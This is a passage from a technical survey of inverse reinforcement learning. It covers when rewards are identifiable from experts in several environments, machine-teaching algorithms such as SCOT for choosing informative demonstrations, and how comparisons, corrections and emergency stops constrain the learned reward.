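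The effect is like that of drawing two thick lines across each other. If they cross at right angles, the overlap is a small square, but if they are nearly parallel it is long and thin. Suppose the learned reward makes each expert's policy optimal to within ε̂. Then the regret in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. An angle of 10° makes this bound about 66 times as large as an angle of 90° does. Exact identification is therefore unnecessary if some regret is acceptable.

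A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert carries over with little regret if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a slight change in the dynamics can make two rewards disagree completely, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward, and their regret bound grows with that limit. Without a limit, the hidden shaping terms can be large enough for a tiny change in the dynamics to cause a serious mistake.

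The constants make the two-expert guarantee very weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, four actions, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy coefficient of 1, the product of just two factors in the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that they describe the worst case.

Their experiment is better evidence that the angle matters. They learned a reward from two experts on a windy grid, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and as it grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but the actions switched around.

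### Payoffs in games with rivals

Economists face the same problem when they infer what a firm gains from its decisions. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms whose payoffs also depend on what their rivals do. A researcher who sees how a firm responds to its rivals' usual behaviour can infer only an average of the firm's payoffs over the rivals' possible actions.

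New dynamics separate immediate payoffs from future ones, as in the example with the buttons, but they do not reveal the individual payoffs behind this average. To recover those, the researcher has to see rivals follow different policies. If the payoff can take any value for each combination of state and actions, identification requires two sets of dynamics and at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival policies, rounded up, where M is the number of states and B is the number of combinations of rival actions. With two states and one rival who either enters a market or stays out, the minimum is three policies. Having more dynamics does not make up for having too few policies, or the reverse.

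Liu and Lin also find that a payoff can be identifiable but still hard to measure. Three rival policies that enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition, but they are so similar that the researcher would need an enormous amount of data. Making the policies ten times more alike requires about 100 times as much data if the rivals' effects add up, and about 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on pairs of rivals jointly.

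Data on US airlines show how serious this can be. Liu and Lin examined 2,204 cases, each a route in one quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there was little variation in its behaviour to learn from. Even the best-measured effect of a rival had an interval 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units. Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much data.

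### When one environment is enough

As the chessboard example showed, one environment can be enough if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They argue that a state-only reward can be disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

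Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a policy, and trains the policy to fool the classifier. The classifier's score has two parts, g(s) and γh(s′) − h(s). The second part has the form of a shaping reward, so it can account for the expert's expectations about the future, and the learner keeps only g as its reward. They show that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In random environments with 16 states, a state-only reward learned this way gave optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed. A learned reward that could also depend on the action gave behaviour only slightly better than random.

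Fu and colleagues also require the dynamics to link all the states, in the sense described earlier for the chessboard. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample showing that this is not enough when the dynamics are random. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. All the states are linked, but no action makes the good state more likely, so the expert picks actions at random, just as it would if the reward were constant.

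Cao and colleagues repair the condition for random dynamics by also requiring that, in each state, the number of actions with independent outcome probabilities match the number of possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the original condition holds but the method fails to find a disentangled reward. It proposes testing instead whether P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the transition matrix.

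A deadline can also take the place of a second environment. Kim and colleagues study deterministic tasks that last for a fixed number of steps, with rewards that may depend on the action but not on the time. At the last step, the expert's choice reflects only the immediate rewards, because there is no future to consider. Earlier choices then show what the expert expects to gain later. This method requires that, after some number of steps, the agent could be in any state. The chessboard robot doesn't meet this requirement because it alternates between white and black squares. Cao and colleagues generalise the result, showing that a long enough task is sufficient if the agent can get from any state to any other and its moves don't follow a fixed cycle like the robot's.

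These shortcuts can lead to wrong predictions when the assumption about the reward is false. Suppose the left button leads to room A and the right button to room B. The rooms are equally good, but pressing left takes effort, which lowers the reward by 2. The expert's behaviour shows that left is worse by 2. A learner that assumes the reward depends only on the state attributes this difference to the rooms, and infers that room A is worth 2.22 less than room B, which becomes 2 after discounting. If an engineer then swaps where the buttons lead, the learner predicts that left will be better by 2, when it is still worse by 2 because of the effort.

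The learner can sometimes detect that the assumption is false. If both buttons led to the same room, no state-only reward could explain why the expert prefers one of them. Cao and colleagues give a set of linear equations that has a solution exactly when some state-only reward fits the policy. But a solution can exist even when the assumption is false. In the example with two rooms, the learner finds a state-only reward that fits the policy perfectly but is wrong.

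### What the learner must already know

The rank condition requires the exact dynamics of both environments. The test can be misleading when the dynamics are estimated, because tiny errors are enough to raise the rank. Rolland and colleagues propose a safer test that checks whether the matrix is far enough from losing rank. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the matrix's second-smallest singular value must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the estimated dynamics.

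The learner also needs an accurate model of the expert. Suppose that after the buttons are swapped, the learner watches a second expert whose entropy coefficient is 0.5 instead of 1, so this expert chooses the better action more consistently. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 1 will infer that left is worse by 14, when it is worse by 7. Averaging 11 and −14 gives −1.5, so the learner concludes that pressing left is bad in itself, although it is worth 2 more than pressing right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can allow for experts who do not quite fit the model, but this adds an error term that reflects how far the experts are from optimal.

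None of the theorems for two environments applies directly to the perfect experts that Larian and colleagues assume. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for such experts without further restrictions, such as a reward with fewer unknowns. Larian and colleagues do restrict the reward, by assuming it is linear, but their teacher still has to work with inequalities.

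The theorems also leave open which environments to use when few demonstrations can be collected. The rank and the principal angles can be computed for any pair, but a large angle reflects blind spots that may never matter in the environments where the robot will work. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a learner that chooses the dynamics for each new demonstration.

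## Choosing the most informative demonstrations in one environment

Most teachers can choose where a demonstration starts, though few can set an environment's dynamics at will. The starting point greatly affects what the learner finds out, even when every demonstration is optimal.

In the six-cell grid of Brown and Niekum, the exit is in the top left corner, the grey cell is next to it, and the true weights are −1 for white and −4 for grey. An expert can start in any cell except the exit. Every start shows that white cells do not have a positive reward, but the starts differ in what they show about grey:

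| Starting cell | Expert's route | Penalty for grey compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up | No information |
| Grey cell | Left | At least 0.1 times as large |
| Bottom middle | Left, up | At least as large |
| Bottom right | Left, left, up | At least as large |
| Top right | Down, left, left, up | At least 2.539 times as large |

The figure of 0.1 arises because an expert in the grey cell could have bumped into the edge and spent another step on grey. The first four demonstrations together still fit weights of −1 and −1, which the demonstration from the top right rules out by itself.

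Brown and Niekum define a policy's behavioural equivalence class as the set of reward weights that make the policy optimal. In this grid, the class contains the weights with w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539 · w₀ ≥ w₁. Any set of optimal demonstrations leaves a feasible reward region that contains this class. Once the region equals the class, further demonstrations in the same environment cannot narrow it.

### Shrinking the feasible region

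The earlier algorithm of Cakmak and Lopes chooses demonstrations to make the feasible region as small as possible. It estimates the region's size by drawing random weights from a hypercube and computing the fraction that satisfy every constraint so far. At each step it adds the demonstration that lowers this fraction the most, and it stops when the fraction falls below a threshold.

On the navigation maps, the algorithm picked starting points where the expert had a close choice. For example, when dark ground used more battery than light ground, it started the robot where the long way round was only just better than the short cut, and this one demonstration was enough. With random demonstrations, the learner needed about 16 times as many in two of the tasks and 8 times as many in the other two.

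Brown and Niekum point out that a small region does not guarantee low regret, so the user has to tune the threshold for each environment. If both weights in the six-cell grid lie between −1 and 1, the demonstration from the bottom middle leaves 12.5% of the possible weights and the one from the top right leaves 4.9%. Either demonstration would meet a threshold of 15%, but after the one from the bottom middle the robot might still walk through the grey cell. The algorithm avoids this mistake only because it picks the top right first. With a threshold of 1%, it would never stop, because no demonstration can shrink the region below 4.9%.

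The fraction also becomes hard to estimate when there are many features. If a learner knows only whether each of 20 weights is positive or negative, the feasible region is about one millionth of the hypercube. A million random samples would contain about one feasible point, which is too few to compare demonstrations.

Ties cause a different failure. Suppose the expert sometimes crosses 3 cells of road and sometimes 1 cell of mud, because both cost 3 in total. The learner can infer that mud is exactly three times as bad as road. The feasible weights now lie on a plane, which has no volume, so the algorithm reports that no uncertainty remains. But the learner may know nothing about water. (A tie between routes with identical feature counts is harmless, since it gives no constraint at all.)

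### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum avoid volumes altogether. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works out which half-spaces define the behavioural equivalence class and looks for a few demonstrations that show all of them. It has six steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for w*. This is the only full reinforcement learning problem that SCOT has to solve.
2. Calculate the expected feature counts that follow each action in each state, known as successor features. They satisfy μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)], where φ(s) lists the features of state s and μ(s′) is the expected feature count from the next state onwards under the optimal policy.
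3. Turn every comparison between an optimal action and an alternative into a half-space. The six-cell grid has five cells with three alternatives each, which makes 15 comparisons.
4. Remove the redundant half-spaces by linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. For each half-space, the program checks whether the others already imply it. For example, w₀ ≥ w₁ is redundant in the grid, because 2.539 · w₀ ≥ w₁ and w₀ ≤ 0 together imply it. Only these two half-spaces remain.
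5. Generate candidate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and record which of the remaining half-spaces each one shows.
6. Pick the demonstration that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left. In the grid, the demonstration from the top right covers both at once.

This is an instance of set cover, the problem of picking the fewest sets that together contain every required element. The elements are the half-spaces, and each demonstration is a set of them. A half-space that remains after step 4 does not follow from the others, so at least one demonstration has to show it directly.

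*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a learner that copies the expert's policy by learning a linear score for each action. In one example, a game with six slots, the player must take the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost of those tied. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two well-chosen demonstrations teach the whole rule because the learner scores each slot using only its position and the diamond's number of edges.

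Any non-constant reward inside the behavioural equivalence class gives zero regret, but one on the edge of the class may not, although Brown and Niekum say that it does. For example, weights of 0 for white and −1 for grey satisfy both constraints in the six-cell grid, yet they make wandering on white cells forever as good as leaving. A robot that wandered from the top right would lose 5.9 in true return. Bharti and colleagues exclude such cases by having the learner keep only weights that make the demonstrated action strictly better than the others.

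### How well SCOT performs

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a state-action pair, meaning one state and the expert's action there. A standard IRL algorithm then inferred a reward from the chosen pairs.

| Method | State-action pairs | Regret | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
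| Volume method, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT without step 4 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stopped too early, even when it ran for almost three hours. SCOT took about a second and left almost no regret. Keeping redundant half-spaces nearly quadrupled the number of pairs without any clear benefit.

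A random baseline, reported only in the appendix, used about as many pairs as SCOT and left a regret of 0.015, far below that of the volume method. Most of SCOT's advantage over the volume method in this test therefore comes from giving enough demonstrations. Its careful selection still matters, since the learner chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states with SCOT and 10.1% with random pairs, but most of the extra mistakes lost little reward.

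Ties do not fully explain the failures of the volume method. In another test on 6-by-6 grids, Brown and Niekum used an expert who always took the same action in a given state, so the demonstrations contained no ties. The volume method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

They also used SCOT as a benchmark for active learners. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, all the methods did about equally well at first. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the best action ended up no better than asking at random, but asking about the state where it risked the largest loss came close to SCOT.

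### What the greedy choice guarantees

Always taking the demonstration that covers the most does not necessarily produce the smallest set. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor, about 0.63, applies to the different problem of covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

One argument gives the right bound for each problem. Suppose there are n half-spaces and the best possible teacher needs k demonstrations to cover them all. Those k demonstrations also cover whatever is still uncovered at any point, so at least one of them covers 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t steps, the number of uncovered half-spaces is therefore at most

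n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ ≤ n · e^(−t/k)

After k steps, at most 1/e of the half-spaces are left, so greedy selection has covered at least 63% of what the best k demonstrations cover. A full cover requires the number left to fall below 1, which may take up to k · ln(n) steps, rounded up. The guarantee for a full cover therefore weakens logarithmically as the number of half-spaces grows.

A small example shows the difference. Thirty half-spaces are arranged in two rows of 15, and two demonstrations each cover a different row. Four others cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 half-spaces, always half from each row and without overlap. The greedy teacher starts with the demonstration that covers 16, because the row demonstrations cover only 15. Each row then has 7 half-spaces left, so the demonstration that covers 8 adds the most, and the teacher continues this way until it has used all four. The two row demonstrations would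 have been enough, so the teacher uses twice the minimum, whereas a factor of 0.63 would allow at most 1.58 times the minimum. It is unclear whether a navigation task could produce this exact pattern, but the proof in the paper relies only on general results about covering, so it cannot rule the pattern out.

The 0.63 factor does apply to the volume method, and Cakmak and Lopes use it for the reduction in uncertainty, citing a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. But their formula needs a correction, because they define the score as minus the fraction of weights that remain. Multiplying a negative score by 0.63 raises it, so the formula would require the greedy choice to score higher than the best one. The theorem works if the score is the fraction of weights removed.

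Bharti and colleagues prove that, in their setting, finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to find it in every case. They also prove that an efficient approximation comes within a factor of log(|A| − 1) of the smallest size, where |A| is the number of actions. The number of actions matters because one demonstrated choice rules out at most |A| − 1 alternatives. The formula can hold only up to a constant, since it gives zero when there are two actions.

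Because SCOT can pick more demonstrations than necessary, an active learner could in principle beat it.

### A learner that expects to be taught

Ordinary IRL treats the starting points of demonstrations as arbitrary. A learner that knows a teacher chose them can also learn from what the teacher left out. Brown and Niekum turn this idea into an algorithm called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It scores a possible reward R, given demonstrations D, by

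P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) × Π P((s, a) | R)

The product on the right is the usual measure of how well the demonstrated actions fit the reward. To calculate the information gap, the learner assumes R is the true reward and runs SCOT to find the demonstrations a good teacher would have given. It then compares how closely the real demonstrations and SCOT's demonstrations match the half-spaces of R's equivalence class. λ expresses how confident the learner is that the real demonstrations are informative, and is unrelated to entropy here. When λ is zero, BIO-IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

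Suppose a learner sees one demonstration in the six-cell grid, starting from the bottom middle. Using ordinary IRL, it can conclude only that grey is at least as bad as white. A learner that expects good teaching will also lean towards a smaller penalty for grey, because a teacher who thought grey was more than 2.539 times as bad as white would have started in the top right.

In a simulated task, a robot had to move a ball into one of four bins. Brown and Niekum generated 50 random rewards and used SCOT to choose the demonstrations. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL.

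That test used the kind of teacher that BIO-IRL assumes. With a careless teacher, the same reasoning misleads the learner. For example, if the true weights in the grid are −1 and −4 and the teacher starts in the bottom middle by chance, the learner will lean towards the wrong answer. This could easily happen with human teachers, since few of Cakmak and Lopes's participants taught optimally when given no advice.

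### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

SCOT assumes that the learner uses the same features as the teacher and turns every demonstration into a permanent constraint. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that lacks some of the teacher's features. Its simplest example is a row of five cells with rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell.

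An optimal expert moves to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step. The learner sees only how often the expert visits the middle cell, so it might equally well go to the left-hand end, where it would average −0.75. A suboptimal demonstration is safer here. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner can average while matching those visits is −0.25.

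Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk:

ρ = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

The matrix A converts the true features into those the learner observes, so a vector v with Av = 0 is a difference in features that the learner cannot observe. When w* has length 1, the risk is the length of the part of w* that the learner cannot observe, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the five-cell example the risk is 1, because the only cell the learner can recognise has a reward of zero. Teaching it to recognise the right-hand cell would lower the risk to 0.77, and teaching it to recognise the left-hand cell as well would lower it to 0.45.

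If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts exactly in the features it can see, their true returns differ by at most the risk ρ times the largest possible distance between the feature counts of two policies. Haug and colleagues found that this bound is often too pessimistic, so learners with a high risk can still do well. But choosing new features to reduce the risk worked better than choosing them at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with each possible feature in turn, which takes much longer and requires knowing how the learner learns.

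A learner may also have preferences of its own. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) simulated learners that collect objects but prefer to avoid cells of certain colours. Stars were worth 1 and plus signs 0.9. One learner avoided green cells, which lay near the stars. A teacher that ignored this preference demonstrated how to reach the stars, and the learner's average reward was 0.01. Taking the preference into account raised it to 7.20, close to the 8.00 that a learner without such preferences achieved.

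The second teacher knew the learner's preferences in advance. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested a teacher that did not. It gave a demonstration, watched what the learner did and adjusted the next demonstration. In their simulations, its results came close to those of a teacher with full knowledge.

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of adaptation to a learner that adjusts its weights slightly after each demonstration. A teacher with access to the update rule can pick the demonstration that moves the weights closest to the target. Under some further conditions, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable regret. A second teacher, without access to the rule, periodically tests the learner and demonstrates the task where the learner's return differs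 most from the expert's.

In a driving simulation, both adaptive teachers taught much faster than a teacher that chose demonstrations at random. However, the second method can get stuck. In one version, the driver earned 1 point for using the carpool lane but lost 5 if police were present, a rule that a learner with a linear reward could not represent. The teacher kept returning to the carpool lane because the gap there stayed large, and the learner did worse overall than with random teaching. With a more flexible reward function, the learner did well.

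*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) chooses demonstrations using only the current policies of the teacher and the learner. It picks the demonstration with the highest probability under the teacher's policy relative to the learner's. This method beat SCOT in a similar driving simulation, but the test did not suit SCOT, which chooses all its demonstrations in advance for a learner that never forgets. The learner in the test had a nonlinear reward function and could get worse at tasks it had already mastered.

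Adaptive teachers need a way to find out the learner's current reward estimate. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher infers this estimate by applying IRL to the learner's own trajectories. Old trajectories can mislead the teacher because the learner's estimate changes after every demonstration.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts SCOT to people, who, unlike the learner SCOT assumes, may struggle to learn from only a few demonstrations of very close choices. Removing visual clutter and changing little between successive demonstrations improved people's performance on difficult tests. Ordering the demonstrations from easy to hard had no strong effect.

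### Why success in one environment is not enough

SCOT ensures zero regret only in the environment where it teaches, even when every assumption about the learner holds. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, consider a teacher who gives the same demonstrations to learners with different dynamics, such as people with different motor skills. They prove that for any set of demonstrations that leaves out at least one state, there are two learners who will learn different policies. Showing the action for every state doesn't solve the problem, because the right action may depend on the dynamics.

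The example with road, mud and water shows that SCOT may teach the learner little about the reward. In environment A, the expert takes a path with 4 cells of road rather than one with 5 cells of road or one with 2 cells of mud. This one demonstration covers the whole equivalence class, so SCOT stops. Weights of −1 for road, −2.1 for mud and +5 for water fit the demonstration and give zero regret in A. With the same weights, the robot goes into the water in environment B, for a regret of 6, and through the mud in environment C, for a regret of 1.

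## What each type of feedback tells the learner

A demonstration does not show how the worse options rank among themselves, as we saw with the road and mud routes in environment A. Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops can therefore give the learner information about the reward that demonstrations don't. How much they help depends on how much feedback the teacher can give and how often people make mistakes.

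### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the person sees the options, as when comparing two trajectories, but often the options are implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to leave it running.

To learn from a choice, the robot needs the set of options and the trajectory each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues call matching options to trajectories "grounding". For example, they ground "off" in a trajectory where the robot carries on until someone presses the off button, then stays still for the remaining time.

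The person picks better options more often, but not always. The probability of picking option c is

P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where R(c) is the return of the trajectory that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality coefficient β plays the same role as 1/λ for an entropy-regularised expert. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. In environment A, where the three routes have returns of −4, −5 and −6, a person with β = 1 picks the best route 67% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 picks it 37% of the time.

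Larian and colleagues use this model for four types of feedback. In the table, ξ is a trajectory and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s.

| Feedback | Options | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every action, at each step | Product over the steps of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over all actions b |
| Comparison | Trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ | exp(βR(ξ₁)) / (exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))) |
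| Correction | The robot's trajectory and an improved one | As for a comparison, with the improved one as ξ₁ |
| Emergency stop | Halting the robot or letting it continue | As for a comparison, with the halted trajectory as ξ₁ |

With two options, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)))). If ξ₁ is worse than ξ₂, this probability approaches zero as β grows. A learner that believes the person never errs can therefore discard all weights that make the chosen trajectory worse. The remaining weights satisfy

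w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

where Φ gives a trajectory's feature counts, ξ⁺ is the trajectory the person preferred and ξ⁻ is the other one. A comparison, correction or stop gives one such inequality. A demonstration gives one for every alternative at every step, so ten steps with four actions each can give 30.

The learner's inference from a stop depends on the grounding, which specifies what happens after the stop. In Larian and colleagues' model, a halted robot keeps collecting the reward of the cell it stands on. If that reward is −1 and γ is 0.9, standing there forever gives a total discounted reward of −9 from the next step onwards, so the learner infers that the rest of the plan would have earned less than −9. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume instead that a stop ends the task. The learner can then infer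 only that the rest of the plan would have earned a negative total reward.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "correction". For Larian and colleagues, a correction means that one trajectory is better than another, which Jeon and colleagues call an "improvement". Jeon and colleagues use "correction" for a physical push, which the person chooses from all possible pushes. Each possible push would bend the robot's path differently, so one such correction gives many inequalities.

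The same approach works for less obvious evidence. If a room has a paved path and a spotless carpet, a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet. Jeon and colleagues suggest that even the type of feedback someone gives is informative, since a person who switches the robot off has chosen not to correct it. When the options are implicit, though, the robot may be wrong about what they were.

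### Unlimited feedback favours comparisons

Larian and colleagues ask how small the feasible region becomes when a teacher gives unlimited feedback of one type in a single environment. In Propositions 1, 2 and 3, they state that comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than demonstrations, corrections and stops, respectively.

The argument is that comparisons can rank any two trajectories, so they can supply every inequality that the other types supply. The other types can't rank every pair, because demonstrations don't rank two suboptimal trajectories, corrections only rank trajectories with the same starting state, and stops only rank a plan against halting partway through it.

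The six-cell grid of Brown and Niekum shows how large the difference can be. Demonstrations there can show only that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white. Suppose the teacher instead ranks three routes from the top right cell, in two of which the robot first wastes time by pushing against the edge:

| Route | White count | Grey count | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two steps, then go around | 5.22 | 0 | −5.22 |
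| Through the grey cell | 1.81 | 0.90 | −5.41 |
| Wait three steps, then go around | 5.70 | 0 | −5.70 |

The first route beats the second, so grey must be at least 3.79 times as bad as white. The second beats the third, so grey can be at most 4.32 times as bad. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, these two comparisons leave 0.4% of the possible weights, whereas all the demonstrations together leave 4.9%.

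The extra precision makes no difference to the robot's behaviour in this grid, but it could in one with a longer detour.

Two corrections would have worked just as well here, because all three routes start in the same cell. Larian and colleagues confirm in their appendix that corrections tell the learner less than rankings only if the environment has at least two starting states and some ranking of routes from different starting states adds information.

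As printed, the paper's formula for corrections covers every pair of trajectories with the same start, in both orders, which would force all those trajectories to have equal returns. The formula makes sense only if the corrected trajectory is better, and the formula for stops needs the same condition.

### What a stop leaves open

Lemma 1 in Larian and colleagues' paper explains one limitation of stops. If a person halts the robot at step t, the difference in feature counts is

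Φ(halted) − Φ(ξ) = γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ) · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ γᵏ φ(sₖ, aₖ)

where φ lists the features of a single step and the sum runs over the steps k after t. Everything on the right comes from the trajectory itself. Stopping a robot on a trajectory that never crosses water therefore reveals nothing about the weight for water, while a comparison with a trajectory that does cross it can.

The lemma is about one trajectory, but Proposition 3 is about the stops on all trajectories, which together may cover every feature. The proof does not show why something must still be missing in that case, and the appendix assumes that it is.

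Stops can fail to determine the reward even when they cover every feature. In the six-cell grid, suppose the robot plans to step from the top right onto the grey cell, wait there for two steps and then leave. The plan's total penalty from the next step onwards is 10.4, compared with 9 for standing still, so the person halts the robot. This shows that grey is at least 3.42 times as bad as white, which is more than any demonstration in the grid can show. But weights of +1 for white and −10 for grey also fit this and every other correct stop in the grid, because stops there can show that a plan is worse than standing still but not that standing still is bad. A robot with those weights would stay on the white cells forever.

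### Ties can reverse the order

Proposition 1 fails in some environments where two trajectories are equally good. Suppose three trajectories from the same start have feature counts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the true weights are (1, 1). The first two have a return of 1 and the third has a return of 0.

Larian and colleagues define the comparison region using only pairs where one trajectory is strictly better. The first trajectory beats the third, so w₁ ≥ 0, and the second beats the third, so w₂ ≥ 0. The tie between the first two gives no inequality. A quarter of all possible weights remain, including (1, 0) and (0, 1).

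Demonstrations reveal more in this case. A demonstration of the first trajectory shows that it is at least as good as the second, so w₁ ≥ w₂, and a demonstration of the second gives w₂ ≥ w₁. Together they imply w₁ = w₂, which leaves a single line of weights with zero area. The demonstration region is therefore inside the comparison region, which is the reverse of the containment in the proposition.

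The appendix excludes such cases with a genericity assumption. Unlimited feedback of the other type must leave some true ranking undetermined, and the weights that would reverse that ranking must fill a region with positive volume. A line has no volume, so the example does not meet this assumption.

The appendix also offers a simpler condition that is supposed to guarantee this, but it isn't enough. It requires only two suboptimal trajectories whose order the demonstrations leave open. We can show the problem by giving the three trajectories a third feature with a count of 0, adding a fourth trajectory with counts of (0, 0, −1), and setting the third true weight to 1. The demonstrations do not show whether the third trajectory is better than the fourth, so the condition holds. But the demonstrations still force w₁ = w₂, which the comparisons do not.

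Letting people answer "equally good" would fix the main problem, because a tie would give both inequalities and comparisons would again supply everything that demonstrations do. The two regions might still be the same size, as in the example with three trajectories.

Ties between routes with different feature counts are unlikely when the weights are random, but more likely when someone designs a task by hand with round numbers.

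### What a limited budget buys

Unlimited feedback is a theoretical limit, so Larian and colleagues also tested budgets of 1 to 20 queries, where a query is one piece of feedback. They used a single grid with two features. For each type of feedback and each budget, they drew 100 random sets of queries and estimated what fraction of a disc of possible weights remained.

Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. A single demonstration reduced it to a narrow wedge, and further ones changed little. Comparisons started with a much larger region and came close to the demonstrations' region only at about 15 queries or more. Corrections and stops levelled off at large regions, and stops left the largest.

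Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations are still ahead of comparisons at 20 queries. With an unlimited budget, they found that comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Their claim that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows is an inference from the unlimited case, and their measurements do not show the crossover.

The random queries are also a poor guide to what a good teacher could do. With two features, the feasible region is a wedge with only two sides, so two well-chosen comparisons can narrow it as much as a large number of random ones. In the six-cell grid, two comparisons did better than every possible demonstration. With more features, the region can have many more sides, and a teacher may need many more comparisons.

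The study also counts each query as one unit, whether it gives one inequality or dozens. This favours demonstrations, which usually take people more effort. In the grid that Larian and colleagues used, one demonstration was worth roughly 15 to 20 random comparisons. If a comparison takes five seconds and a demonstration takes 30, the demonstration is the better use of time. If the demonstration takes two minutes, 24 comparisons would fit in the same time and would probably leave a smaller region. These times are only illustrative, but the ranking can depend on how long each type of query takes.

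Reducing the effort needed to give corrections and stops would not help in the same way, because their regions had almost stopped shrinking. Stops also take more time than the second needed to press a button, because someone has to watch the robot until it does something wrong.

Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot should pick the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. They note that the method could easily account for the human time each type of feedback takes. In their experiments, which did not account for this time, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

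### When people make mistakes

Learning from strict inequalities is risky when people make mistakes, because a single wrong answer removes the true weights from the feasible region and no later feedback can bring them back. If a person gets 10% of comparisons wrong, the chance of answering 20 correctly without a mistake is 12%.

After a mistake, a learner with a finite β lowers the probability of the true weights but does not rule them out. Suppose the person chooses an option whose return is 2 lower than that of the best one. Ghosal and colleagues show that the probability of this choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β). This bound is 0.14 if the learner assumes β = 1, but only 0.00005 if it assumes β = 5. Overestimating β therefore makes the learner lower the probability of the true weights too much after a mistake.

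Underestimating β does less damage than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the feedback whatever β the learner assumes, so a low β only makes the learner less confident.

The test used simulated grids where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. A simulated person first gave feedback on four known rewards, five times for each, and this feedback was used to estimate β. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the learner with the estimated β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value.

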